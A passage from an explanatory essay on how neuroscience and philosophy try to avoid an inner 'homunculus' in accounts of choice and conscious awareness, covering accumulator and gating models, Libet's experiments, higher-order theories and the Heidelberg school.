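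Mutual inhibition enlarges any lead by a fifth at every step, so a modest advantage soon becomes hard to reverse. A low threshold makes choices faster but more dependent on luck. If the threshold had been 9, the crisps would have won at step 2.

Each population responds to its own input and to the other's activity, and the choice consists of one of them crossing the threshold. Nothing in this system compares the carrot with the crisps. But this removes the chooser only if we can also explain why the threshold is as high as it is and why seeing a carrot counts as evidence for eating it, both of which I have assumed. If a theorist says that the executive sets these values, the theory still has a homunculus, which now sets the values instead of making the choice.

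### Detecting conflict without an observer

The threshold is one setting that can adjust itself. At step 5 in the table both populations are very active, so the options are in conflict. Multiplying the two activities gives a simple measure of conflict, which here is about 244. The same total activity split into 29.4 and 2 would give only 59. A circuit whose activity rises with this product could raise the threshold, giving the noise more time to average out. Psychologists call this conflict monitoring, but it doesn't require an observer. The circuit only slows the choice down, so it needs no information about what the options are or which is better.

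Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, tested this idea on 30 people. Letters and symbols appeared one at a time in coloured frames. Participants had to remember the item if its frame was red, and keep what they already had in mind if it was blue. On every trial they also pressed a button to show whether the item matched the last red-framed item of the same category. So three things could change from one trial to the next: whether to store the item, which remembered item was relevant, and which button to press.

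People responded more slowly when any of these changed. Two changes together slowed them by less than the sum of the separate delays, which suggests that the brain handles the changes partly in parallel. The researchers then fitted the responses with a drift diffusion model, in which a single noisy quantity moves between two thresholds, one for each answer. The fitted threshold was higher for all three kinds of change. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of response times and did not observe the threshold directly, but it is what we would expect if conflict of any kind slows responses through one mechanism, which they place in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

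### Learning when to open the gate

People can hold only a few items in working memory, the short-term store they use for reasoning and acting. The store has to be updated to stay current, but if every new sight could overwrite its contents, a distraction would erase what they need. Something has to let in what will matter later and keep out the rest. If that were a gatekeeper who knew what would matter later, it would be an intelligent homunculus.

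The prefrontal cortex basal ganglia working memory model, or PBWM, explains choice without a homunculus. In this model, neurons at the front of the brain keep an item in mind by exciting one another. The gate to this store is closed by default because an output nucleus of the basal ganglia fires steadily and inhibits the thalamus, a relay that would otherwise help new input displace the old. "Go" neurons in the striatum, another part of the basal ganglia, open the gate by silencing the output nucleus, which releases the thalamus and lets the new item in. "NoGo" neurons have the opposite effect.

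The modellers borrowed this circuit from research on movement, where the evidence for it is more direct. Schroll and Hamker (2013), in *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions*, describe how firing in an output nucleus of the basal ganglia responds to electrical stimulation of the motor cortex. It rises after about 8 milliseconds, dips at about 21 and rises again at about 30. By blocking parts of the circuit chemically, researchers traced the dip, which corresponds to the release of the brake, to the pathway that runs through the Go neurons.

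In PBWM, learning determines when the Go neurons fire. Suppose a simulated network has to remember letters in red frames and ignore letters in blue ones. At first its gate opens at random. Part of the network, the "critic", keeps a running estimate of how much reward to expect, say 0.5. If the gate opens on a red frame and the network later answers correctly, it gets a reward of 1, which is 0.5 more than expected. In the brain, a burst of dopamine would signal this difference. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (Soni and Frank, 2025), the burst strengthens the connections of the Go neurons that took part in the recent gating. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls short of the estimate, and a dip in dopamine strengthens the connections of the corresponding NoGo neurons.

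After many trials, red frames open the gate and blue frames leave it closed. The network opened the gate on various trials, and the connections that led to reward grew stronger, so it did not need to reason that red-framed letters matter. Soni and Frank show that a network can learn in the same way how to store items. Their networks learned to put several items into one population of neurons, which let them remember more items with less precision, and adapted this strategy to the task.

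### Does the reward bring the decider back?

The "critic" in PBWM only subtracts an expected reward from the reward received, so it doesn't have to recognise good performance, as a homunculus acting as a judge would. The difficulty is explaining where the reward comes from. A thirsty mouse finds water rewarding because of how its body evolved. A student in a laboratory gets no water for pressing the right button, and being right rewards her only because she has taken on the goal of doing the task and something in her can tell whether she has succeeded.

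PBWM theorists treat goals and rules as contents of working memory too, held in areas nearer the front of the brain that have their own gates. What these higher areas hold constrains the gates below them. This would start a regress if every gate needed a higher gate to control when it opens, but the highest gates can open in response to the present input and the history of reward. Ryle's regress of planning ended similarly, with a mechanism that brings the right rule to mind without choosing it intelligently.

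So the reward signal doesn't have to bring the decider back, but the explanation is still incomplete. Programmers define what counts as reward for their networks, and the student's brain has no programmer. A full account would have to explain how a spoken instruction becomes a goal, and how a person's brain detects that she has met it, without assuming a part that simply understands the instruction. *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention* similarly criticizes theories in which an executive in the prefrontal cortex directs attention, and argues that some of the computational models supporting them beg the question.

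Other attempts to do without an executive have also fallen a little short. In 2020 Schmidt, Liefooghe and De Houwer presented a model with no executive that reproduces many of the effects psychologists see when people switch between tasks. Longman (2020), in *A Small Platoon of Idiots Have Been Allowed to Flourish*, grants that the model explains a lot, but thinks it would have trouble explaining several findings, including some from his own eye-tracking studies of attention during task switching.

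### Does the brain have such a gate?

A mechanism that would end the regress matters little if brains don't use it. Fairly broad evidence links the basal ganglia to working memory. According to *The active construction of the visual world*, damage to the caudate, part of the striatum, can impair an animal's performance on tasks that require remembering something over a delay. People whose striatum can make more dopamine also tend to have a larger working memory span, but neither finding shows that the striatum opens a gate.

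Trutti, Sjoerds and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI*, looked for the gate more directly, with an unusually powerful brain scanner. They used a simpler version of the task with coloured frames. When a red frame follows a blue one, the gate has to open, but when it follows another red one, the gate is already open, so any extra activity in the first case should reflect the opening. An earlier study with a weaker scanner had found such activity in the striatum. Trutti and colleagues found none, and their data were about five times more likely if the opening did not activate the striatum than if it did. The striatum did respond when people replaced one letter in memory with another, as did dopamine-producing regions of the midbrain.

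This counts against the claim that the striatum opens the gate, at least as a separate step before new content arrives. It is weaker evidence against the idea that reward-related circuits help determine what people remember. Brain scanners measure blood flow, which changes slowly, so they could miss a brief signal from a small group of neurons.

Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, argue that working memory needs a gate to tie items to their contexts, but not to store a single item on its own. In an earlier experiment by Kessler and colleagues, people who had to remember only one letter responded faster to letters they had to store than to letters they had to ignore. Attending to a letter seems to have been enough to put it in memory, and removing it seems to have taken extra work. When people had to remember two letters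 and which side of the screen each belonged to, storing took longer than ignoring.

If Kessler and Verschooren are right, PBWM covers less of working memory than its name suggests. But Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank's participants had to keep a letter and a symbol apart, and Kessler and Verschooren also expect gating in that kind of case. The studies therefore agree more than their titles imply.

Van Gils and colleagues describe a different way of controlling access to memory. Their simulated network has four control neurons, which respond to properties of an input such as whether it is new or ambiguous. If the input is new, noise and mutual inhibition select an unused memory neuron to store it. If it fits two stored memories equally well, the network retrieves neither until more information arrives. The control neurons cannot do this alone, because the connections among the memory neurons do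 most of the detecting and resolving. Van Gils and colleagues call the model a proof of concept, and it simplifies what a brain does. It shows that a system can have a distinct control structure without the intelligence being located there.

### Moving at no particular moment

Most of these mechanisms use evidence to select among options, so it is less clear how a choice is made when no evidence favours any option. In the 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet studied such a case by asking people to watch a fast clock dial, make a small movement whenever they felt like it, and report where the dial had been when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that begins a second or more before such movements. It began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain decides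 first and the person finds out later, which in effect replaces a conscious inner decider with an unconscious one.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that for most of the build-up nothing has been decided yet. They used a leaky accumulator, whose activity *x* changes over a short time Δt as follows:

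change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δt + noise

Here *I* is a weak, steady push from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, where the push and the leak balance. If that level is slightly below the threshold for moving, the person moves when a chance fluctuation carries *x* over the threshold.

The model also explains why the average recording looks like gradual preparation. Researchers line up the recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it, which selects stretches of noise that ended at the threshold. Because activity at one moment carries over to the next, most of these stretches were rising just before they reached the threshold, so their average slopes upwards even if nothing was preparing a movement.

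To test this, Schurger and colleagues had people do 50 trials of Libet's task. They chose the model's threshold, push and leak to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same values, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in 14 participants from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before movement, and accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average curve. This is better evidence than fitting the model directly to the readiness potential, because the values came from different data.

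They also predicted that if activity is always drifting up and down, people should respond fastest to a signal that arrives while the activity is near the threshold. In another 150 trials, a click sometimes interrupted people and told them to press the button at once. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative, which is the direction of the readiness potential, for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. People couldn't have been preparing for a click that came at random, but a defender of the older view might reply that some clicks came when people were already preparing a movement of their own.

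Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the random input of the original accumulator model, whose noise was independent from one moment to the next, with the slowly varying noise found in neural recordings. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip a tedious wait for a target whenever they chose, and compared these skips with instructed ones. Brain activity became more similar across trials before the self-chosen skips. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise shrank systematically before the action, and Khalighinejad and colleagues suggest that a consistent process of preparation may be at work after all.

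*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) examines how much the fluctuations contribute. An accumulator adds up the steady push as well as the noise, so noise alone does not produce the movement. *Probing for intentions* (2025) reports that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, and that its role in starting actions is still contested.

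The regress doesn't depend on how the dispute over the readiness potential ends. The accumulator model shows that a movement can begin at a definite moment without an earlier choice of that moment, so Ryle's series of volitions need not start. But noise explains only the timing of the movement, not why the person agreed to the experiment or pressed the button instead of waving.

### Choice signals across the mouse brain

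Even if choices come from competition, the competition might take place in one small area that passes the result to the rest of the brain. Researchers used to have trouble testing this because laboratories each recorded from a few areas, during different tasks. In the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, 12 laboratories trained mice on the same task. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report recordings from 139 of these mice in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. They used 699 probes to record from 621,733 neurons or small clusters of neurons in 279 brain areas, and 75,708 of these counted as well-isolated single neurons.

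On each trial a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a delay for a wrong one. The patch varied from high contrast to invisible. It appeared on the left 80 per cent of the time in some blocks of trials, and on the right 80 per cent of the time in others. The mice chose correctly on 81 per cent of all trials. They chose correctly on 59 per cent of trials even when the patch was invisible, because they had learned which side was more likely.

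To find signals of the choice itself, the researchers looked at the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. They compared trials with the same patch side and block type but different turn directions. The activity of about 4 per cent of neurons differed between left and right choices, whereas 0.5 per cent responded differently to the side of the patch just after it appeared. Choice signals appeared in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest were in the hindbrain, which people tend to associate with breathing and basic movement, and some of the earliest appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex.

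Meshulam and colleagues say that their data rule out a model in which only a few systems support a given behaviour. That is true if it means that many systems carry information about the coming choice, but it doesn't follow that all of those systems help to make it. Some may receive a copy of a command from elsewhere, and Meshulam and colleagues say that they could not tell what each system contributes. Earlier experimenters silenced some areas with decision-related activity and found little effect on behaviour, which could mean that the areas didn't matter or that others filled in for them.

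More detailed timing may help. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from over 3,000 sites at once while mice made sequences of licks, and traced where and when signals of a movement decision emerged across more than 20 regions. But even if one area turned out to make every choice, its neurons might still do so by competing, as the carrot and crisps populations do.

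### Do internal models need an interpreter?

Theories of movement face a similar charge. When someone reaches for a cup, signals from her hand arrive too late to guide every moment of the movement. Many researchers therefore think the brain uses internal models. A forward model uses a copy of the command to the muscles to predict the resulting sensory signals, and an inverse model computes which command would produce a desired result. If the actual signals differ from the prediction, the brain corrects the movement and adjusts the models.

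Mangalam (2025) argues in *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* that a model is useful only to something that can interpret it. If the brain contains a model of the arm, something in the brain has to read the prediction and understand the error, and this interpreter starts the homunculus regress.

But the correction can work without anyone reading anything. Suppose one group of neurons fires at a rate of 10 when the command should move the hand 10 centimetres, and another fires at 8 because the hand has moved 8. If the second group inhibits the first, a neuron downstream receives the difference, 2. If that neuron's activity drives the muscles a little further and strengthens or weakens the connections that produced the prediction, the hand reaches the cup and the next prediction is better. We can describe this without words like "read" or "understand", so the regress doesn't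 start.

Mangalam's other objections are stronger. He says researchers use "internal model" to mean a metaphor, a claim about neural circuits or a piece of mathematics, and switch between these meanings when challenged. If almost any behaviour fits some internal model, a good fit is weak evidence that the brain contains one. He also says decades of research have failed to find clear neural implementations. These are reasons to doubt that a particular model is in the brain, even if the model needed no interpreter. Mangalam's preferred alternative, in which movement arises from the coupling of body, brain and surroundings, has to meet the same standard.

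### If only events decide, does anyone act?

Some philosophers worry that explaining a choice without an inner agent leaves no agent at all. J. David Velleman gave the best-known version of this objection in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). On the standard philosophical account, a person's desires and beliefs cause an intention, which causes her body to move. Velleman objected that these are all events that happen in her, so the account includes her only as the place where they occur. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

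In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him into increasingly sharp replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship before they met, and that this resolution made his replies sharp. His desires caused an intention, and the intention caused his behaviour, yet he might well say that his resentment was speaking, not he. If the standard account is true of both this case and ordinary action, it leaves something out.

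Some philosophers answer that the agent herself causes her actions, and that this causation can't be reduced to events in her. This doesn't start the homunculus regress, because the cause is the whole person and not somebody inside her. But it explains little about the movements that Libet studied. As C. D. Broad objected to theories of this kind, a person exists before, during and after the movement, so her existence can't explain why it came at one moment and not ten seconds later. If the theorist adds that something changed in her at that moment, the explanation depends on events again.

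Velleman answered that some mental state plays the agent's part, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When a person weighs two motives, this desire adds its force to whichever offers the better reason, and her siding with that motive consists in this addition. She can step back from her resentment and reject it, but she can't step back from this desire in the same way, since assessing it would already be an exercise of it. One may ask why this desire should count as her when the others do not. And if it has to judge which reason is better, that judging needs a mechanism, or the desire is a homunculus too.

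Denis Buehler's *Explicating agency* starts from an ability simpler than weighing reasons, the ability to guide visual attention. People guide their attention when they search a crowd for a friend, but a sudden flash can also draw it without their guidance. Buehler argues that a person's guiding her attention consists in the operation of her executive system. On this view, the system doesn't guide her attention in her place, just as her stomach and intestines don't digest her lunch in her place. Guided and unguided shifts of attention differ in which processes produce them, and psychologists can study that difference.

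Hirstein (2011), in *The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self*, argues that the self philosophers have looked for is the brain's executive processes. We are aware of what these processes do to our thoughts but not of the processes themselves, which in his view is why David Hume could find no self when he looked inward. This gap in awareness would also explain the appeal of the homunculus, since people who can't observe many separate processes will tend to attribute the results to a single inner person.

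Both proposals rely on the executive system, so they depend on a good explanation of how that system works. If "executive" just names whatever controls behaviour, Hirstein's self is the old homunculus under a new name. If competition, conflict detection and learned gating explain the system, we can say both that the person chose and how. This also suggests an answer about Velleman's angry friend. His resolution shaped his words, but he never compared it with his other aims, such as keeping the friendship. If he had compared them and still ended the friendship, he would have ended it himself, even though this too would have consisted of events in his brain.

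## If a conscious state must be observed, what observes the observer?

Competition between neurons may explain how a person chooses the carrot, but she is usually also aware of seeing it and wanting it. People tend to picture this awareness as an inner look at their own mental states. That picture brings back the regress, because we can ask whether she is aware of the inner look too.

Not every mental state comes with such awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* discusses two well-known examples. David Armstrong described drivers who have been daydreaming and "come to", having barely noticed the last stretch of road. They must have been seeing it, or they would have crashed. People with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex, seem to be blind in one region of their visual field. But when experimenters ask them whether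 an X or an O is there, they guess remarkably well. In both cases, the person seems to see without being aware of seeing. The philosopher David Rosenthal uses the term "transitivity principle" for the idea that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it.

With two further assumptions, this principle leads to a regress.

1. A mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it.
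2. Her awareness of that state is a further mental state.
3. This further state is itself conscious.
4. So she must be aware of it too, which takes yet another conscious state, and so on without end.

This series, which Ryle compared to onion-skins, consists of states instead of agents. It is vicious for the same reason as the homunculus regress, because each state depends on the next to be conscious.

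One way to avoid the regress is to reject the transitivity principle. Fred Dretske held that a state is conscious if it makes the person aware of something, whether or not she is aware of the state. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008) object in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* that subliminal perception also makes people aware of things, since it affects what they do, but it isn't conscious. Most other replies keep the principle and deny either that awareness of a conscious state is a separate state or that it has to be conscious.

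### Two early answers

Aristotle noticed the problem in *De Anima*, in the fourth century BC. He asks whether we perceive that we see by sight or by another sense. Another sense would have to perceive the colour as well as the seeing, so two senses would perceive the same colour. We would then need a third sense to perceive the working of the second, and so on without end, unless some sense perceives itself. If we must eventually accept a sense that perceives itself, he says, we should accept that sight does.

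Caston (2002), in *Aristotle on Consciousness*, reads Aristotle as talking about acts of perceiving, not faculties. On this reading, when someone sees a blue sky, her seeing is a perception of both the sky and itself. Caston points out that the regress depends on an unstated premise, that whenever we perceive something, we also perceive our perceiving of it. Aristotle accepted this premise, but anyone who thinks some perceptions are not themselves perceived can stop the regress after a step or two.

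Aristotle also noticed a difficulty in his own answer. Sight perceives coloured things, so if we see our seeing, the seeing should have a colour. He replied that "perceiving by sight" has more than one meaning. For example, we tell darkness from light by sight, but not in the way we tell one colour from another.

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano considered the regress as an argument for unconscious mental states. If a mind cannot hold infinitely many acts of awareness at once, the series has to end somewhere, apparently with a state of which the person is unaware. Brentano thought there were no such states, and concluded that hearing a trumpet and being aware of hearing it are a single act. Thomasson explains in *After Brentano* that, on his view, the person attends only to the sound, because attention can have only one focus at a time. Brentano called the sound the primary object of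 the act and the hearing its secondary object, which the person apprehends only incidentally.

Brentano held that every mental state is conscious, but absent-minded drivers seem to have mental states of which they are unaware. Thomasson replies that we can keep Brentano's account of what makes a state conscious without accepting that every state is conscious. The driver's seeing would then lack the self-awareness that conscious seeing has.

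### An unconscious thought

Rosenthal stops the regress by denying that the awareness has to be conscious. Suppose a woman hears a trumpet. On his theory, her hearing is conscious because she also has a thought that she is hearing a trumpet. She is usually unaware of this higher-order thought, and becomes aware of it only when she introspects, by having another thought about it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats these thoughts as theoretical posits, so the fact that people rarely notice them is no objection.

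Explaining consciousness in terms of being conscious of something isn't circular. Rosenthal and Weisberg argue that subliminal perception makes a person conscious of a thing through a state that is not itself conscious. A theorist can therefore first explain what it is to be conscious of something, then use that to explain conscious states.

If the observing thought is itself unconscious, then one unconscious state has to make another state conscious, and it is hard to see how. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a rock doesn't become conscious when someone has a belief about it. A defender can reply that a "conscious" state is by definition a mental state that the person is suitably aware of being in, and a rock is not a state anyone is in. This answers the rock objection, but it doesn't explain why hearing a trumpet should feel like anything when the thought is present if it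 would feel like nothing otherwise.

Rosenthal and Weisberg answer with the example of a beginner who may not be able to tell two wines apart until she learns words for their flavours. They infer that the new concepts give her more fine-grained thoughts about her own sensations, and that these thoughts change what tasting is like for her. If thoughts can refine an experience, they argue, thoughts can presumably also make it like something in the first place. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, "oaky" is a concept of the wine, not of anyone's experience of it, so the example may not involve higher-order thoughts at all. Even if it does, refining an experience is a much smaller task than producing one.

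Another difficulty is that a higher-order thought could occur without the state it is about. Rosenthal accepts this possibility and cites dental patients who report pain although the relevant nerves are dead. Their fear and the noise and vibration of the drill lead them to think they are in pain. In his view, this thought is enough for conscious pain. A critic can say that the patients vividly imagined pain, or that expecting it caused a real sensation. Ned Block objects that pain is awful, and that there is no reason why a mere thought that one is in pain should be awful too.

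Rosenthal replies that consciousness is a matter of how our mental lives appear to us, and that such appearances can be wrong. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in an object, and they may be aware of seeing it as it was even though their visual systems have registered the change. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about what they are perceiving, but it doesn't show that a thought about a pain that doesn't exist would hurt. If it would, the thought alone determines what the experience is like, and the pain it is about contributes nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether there is more to being in pain than its appearing to us that we are.

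Higher-order theories may also deny experience to many creatures that seem to have it. Peter Carruthers once held that a state is conscious if it is available to higher-order thought, which requires some grasp of what minds are. He concluded that pain feels like nothing to most animals and young infants, and thought contrary intuitions deserved no weight. He has since given up higher-order theories.

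### A state that represents itself

Uriah Kriegel avoids positing an unconscious observer by making the conscious state its own observer. On his self-representational theory, when a woman hears a trumpet, her hearing represents both the trumpet and itself. Her awareness of the hearing is then as conscious as the hearing, and no further state is needed.

The simplest version holds that being aware of something and being aware of that awareness are the same state. Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Dual-Framing Theory of Consciousness*, attributes a view like this to Brentano. Just as people conceive of Venus in two ways, as the morning star and as the evening star, someone who consciously sees a tree is in a single state that we can describe in two ways, as awareness of the tree or as awareness of that awareness. Both descriptions are equally accurate. Kriegel admits that this raises a difficulty.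 If some feature of the state makes both descriptions accurate, that feature seems to be what consciousness is, and if nothing does, the view is a little mysterious. The view also fits badly with the common idea that brain states represent things partly by being caused by them, since a state doesn't cause itself.

In his own theory, Kriegel therefore gives the conscious state two parts. One part represents the other and, because the two are closely integrated, indirectly represents the whole. He compares this to seeing an apple by seeing its front surface. In *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* (2014), Phillips rejects this principle of indirect representation and offers counterexamples.

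Dividing the state also makes the theory more like Rosenthal's. One part could represent an experience of yellow while the other is an experience of green, so error is possible again. Rosenthal and Weisberg question whether the parts always belong to one state. Someone who consciously doubts that it will rain must be aware of doubting it. Doubting something isn't asserting it, but being aware of something involves an attitude like assertion. They argue that a single state can't have both attitudes, so the awareness must be a separate state. Kriegel could reject this way of counting states, but he would then have to explain what integration adds that a reliable connection between two separate states would not.

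A regress might also arise inside a single state. If the hearing presents itself completely, it has to present the sound, its presenting of the sound, its presenting of that presenting, and so on. Marchesi argues in *Brentanian Inner Consciousness and the Infinite Regress Problem* (2019) that Brentano's account contains an internal regress of this type. Mark Textor replies to similar charges in *A Relation 'that relates itself to itself', Some Regress Threats*. On his reading, Brentano does not claim that the awareness presents itself *as* a presentation of itself. This matters because something can apply to itself without representing that it does, as with the sentence "every sentence in this paragraph is in English."

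### The shabby schoolmaster

Representing oneself is not enough for self-awareness, however. The physicist Ernst Mach told how he once boarded a bus, exhausted after a night on a train, and saw a man getting on at the other end. He thought the man looked like a shabby schoolmaster, then realized he was looking at himself in a large mirror. His first thought was about himself, and it may have been accurate, but he wasn't yet aware of himself as himself.

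A group of German philosophers around Dieter Henrich used this gap to attack the idea that self-awareness comes from representing oneself. Their critic Ernst Tugendhat named them the Heidelberg school. Zahavi (2007) sets out their objection in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, and we can put it in steps.

1. Suppose that a person's awareness of her own pain comes entirely from a second state that represents the pain.
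2. The pain has to appear to her as her own. It isn't enough that the second state happens to be about a pain that is hers, just as it wasn't enough that Mach was looking at Mach.
3. So she has to recognise that the pain belongs to the same subject as the second state.
4. To recognise something as her own, she has to know something about herself already and find that it is true of this thing as well.
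5. If this earlier self-knowledge comes from representing herself, she needs still earlier self-knowledge to recognise herself in that representation, and so on. If it does not, representation is not the source of all self-awareness.

Mach can work out that he is the schoolmaster by noticing that the man in the mirror raises his arm whenever Mach does. But he must already know that he is raising his arm, and he can't have learned this from the mirror. A second mirror would only show him another man to identify. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made a similar argument and extended it to introspection. Even if a person could recognise herself as the one self that only she can introspect, she would still have to know that she was the one doing the introspecting.

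Mistakes support the same conclusion. Mach mistook his own coat for a schoolmaster's, but if he had a headache that morning, he could hardly have noticed it and wondered whether it was his or the schoolmaster's. According to Zahavi, this is because people don't inspect a pain and then identify its owner, a step that would leave room for error.

The objection threatens both of the theories above. Rosenthal's higher-order thought has the content "I am hearing a trumpet", so he has to explain how the thinker comes to think of herself as "I". Kriegel's state might represent itself only as Mach represented himself, without representing that it is itself the state represented. Putting the observer and the observed in one state doesn't help, since Mach failed to recognize himself even though he and the schoolmaster were the same man.

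### Awareness before reflection

The Heidelberg philosophers concluded that experience includes awareness of itself before anyone reflects on it. Zahavi and others in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience from the point of view of the person who has it, call this pre-reflective self-consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, it is present whenever someone has an experience, whether or not she inspects the experience, can recognise herself in a mirror or has learned to say "I". Someone absorbed in a film is aware of watching it, in this sense, although she isn't thinking about herself.

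Unlike Brentano's secondary awareness, pre-reflective awareness doesn't have the experience as an object. Henrich at first held that it is not a relation, because any relation between an observer and something observed raises the question of how the two come to be recognised as one. He also thought that it happens without a self and isn't something a person does. Deciding or starting to reflect did require an active self, which he took to be a way of organising consciousness and not its foundation. The regress can't begin on this view, because there is no act of observing at the basic level.

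But the view does little to explain how this awareness comes about. Henrich and his colleague Manfred Frank later accepted that this awareness has some internal structure, and Henrich concluded that we cannot understand how its elements fit together. Zahavi, who agrees with their criticism of reflection, finds this unsatisfying. He asks how something so simple could give rise to reflection, in which a person does divide into examiner and examined. He also thinks they neglect the body and time. For example, they don't adequately explain how someone remembers a past experience as her own.

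Philosophers also disagree about whether people have any such awareness when they are absorbed in what they are doing. Rocco Gennaro, who defends a higher-order theory, objected to a similar claim of Kriegel's, saying that he could find no constant awareness of his own experience when, for example, he was putting together a bookcase. The question is hard to settle by introspection, because looking for the awareness changes the state being examined, and Zahavi's followers can't easily show that any awareness they find was there before they looked.

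### Does anyone have to recognise herself?

Tugendhat thought the Heidelberg problem was a pseudo-problem. On his account, self-awareness is knowledge one can express in the form "I know that I am in pain". Both uses of "I" refer to the speaker, so asking how she knows that the knower and the sufferer are the same person is like asking how she knows that A is A. Zahavi replies that this explains why she can't be wrong about whose pain it is, but not why the pain appears to her as hers. He also asks whether infants and animals, who can't say "I", have any self-awareness on this account.

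Rosenthal accepts that the higher-order thought has to refer to the thinker as herself. He suggests that it does so because she is disposed, if the question arises, to identify the person the thought is about as the person who has it. On this account, she need not make the identification until the question arises. But when she does make it, she has to think of the person who has the thought as herself, which looks like the ability Rosenthal set out to explain.

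A better reply is that self-awareness doesn't have to start with recognition. A car's fuel gauge registers the level in that car's own tank because the manufacturer connected it to that tank, so nothing in the car has to work out whose tank it is. Similarly, the nerves that registered Mach's tired legs ran only from Mach's legs. His eyes could show him anybody, so he had to work out who the man in the mirror was, but he didn't have to work out whose legs were tired. This gives him the self-knowledge prior to recognition that the Heidelberg argument requires, without a further representation for him to recognise.

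The philosopher John Perry describes what changes when recognition does take place. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". On this approach, thinking of something as one's own partly consists in being ready to act on it directly, as hunger moves a person to eat without first discovering who is hungry.

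Zahavi could say that this leaves out what he most wants to explain, since nobody supposes that the car experiences its fuel level as its own. The fuel gauge example shows how a system can have and use information about itself without an endless series of identifications. Whether a headache's being *mine* involves anything more than this is the same dispute that divides Rosenthal from Block. Someone who thinks it does can accept that the example answers the regress and still hold that the experience needs explaining.

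### An observer in the model

Thomas Metzinger and Michael Graziano try to explain why people are so sure there is an inner observer. Both argue that a model in the brain represents the observer, among other things, and that nothing looks at the model.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that the brain constructs a model of the whole organism, including its body, its feelings and its relation to the things it perceives. He calls this self-model transparent because the person can't introspect the processes that produce it and so can't recognise it as a model. When she looks at a cup, she seems to herself simply to be someone looking at a cup. Metzinger concluded that "nobody ever was or had a self", although organisms with self-models do exist.

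Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, starts from attention, the process by which signals compete and some receive more processing than others. His attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention to help control it. The model leaves out physical details such as neurons and competing signals, so when someone attends to an apple, it represents her as having a kind of inner grasp of the apple. If we ask her about it, she draws on this model and says she has a subjective experience. In *Consciousness and the Social Brain* (2013), Graziano compares her to a psychologist's patient who was certain he had a squirrel in his head. Since there was no squirrel, the only thing to explain was the patient's certainty.

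These accounts stop the awareness regress because a model can affect what a person does without anyone inspecting it. It is enough for the model of attention to change what she attends to and says, much as the higher score in the digit recogniser determined what happened next. Metzinger can also answer the Heidelberg objection much as the fuel gauge objection was answered. Mach saw the schoolmaster as an object in front of him and had to discover that the man was himself, but nobody comes across her own self-model and then identifies with it, because it already guides how she perceives and acts.

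A familiar objection is that an illusion of an inner observer needs somebody to have the illusion, and if that were another inner observer, the regress would start again. But the whole person can hold the mistaken belief, as in the case of the squirrel, and her holding it can consist in what she thinks, says and does. Graziano thinks that a person whose brain has such a model will insist that she has an experience over and above her brain's processing of information, and that once we have explained why she insists on this, there is no further experience to explain. A critic can reply that a headache hurts as well as making people say that it hurts, and that the comparison with the squirrel works only if we already assume that no pain is left to explain once we have explained why people say it hurts.

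## How can a loop end a regress?

A self-model of the kind that Metzinger and Graziano describe is part of the brain it models. Brain activity changes the model, which in turn changes brain activity. Several theories rely on a loop like this to end the regress. This could work because an endless series of steps can sometimes settle on a definite result, even though it may seem that neither part of a loop can supply what the other lacks.

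### Fixed points

If you enter any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739 (ThatsMaths, *Tap-tap-tap the Cosine Button*, 2015). Starting from 1, it shows 0.540, 0.858, 0.654, 0.793 and 0.701, and keeps moving up and down by smaller amounts. The number it settles on solves the equation cos *x* = *x*. Mathematicians call it a fixed point of the cosine because pressing the key again leaves it unchanged.

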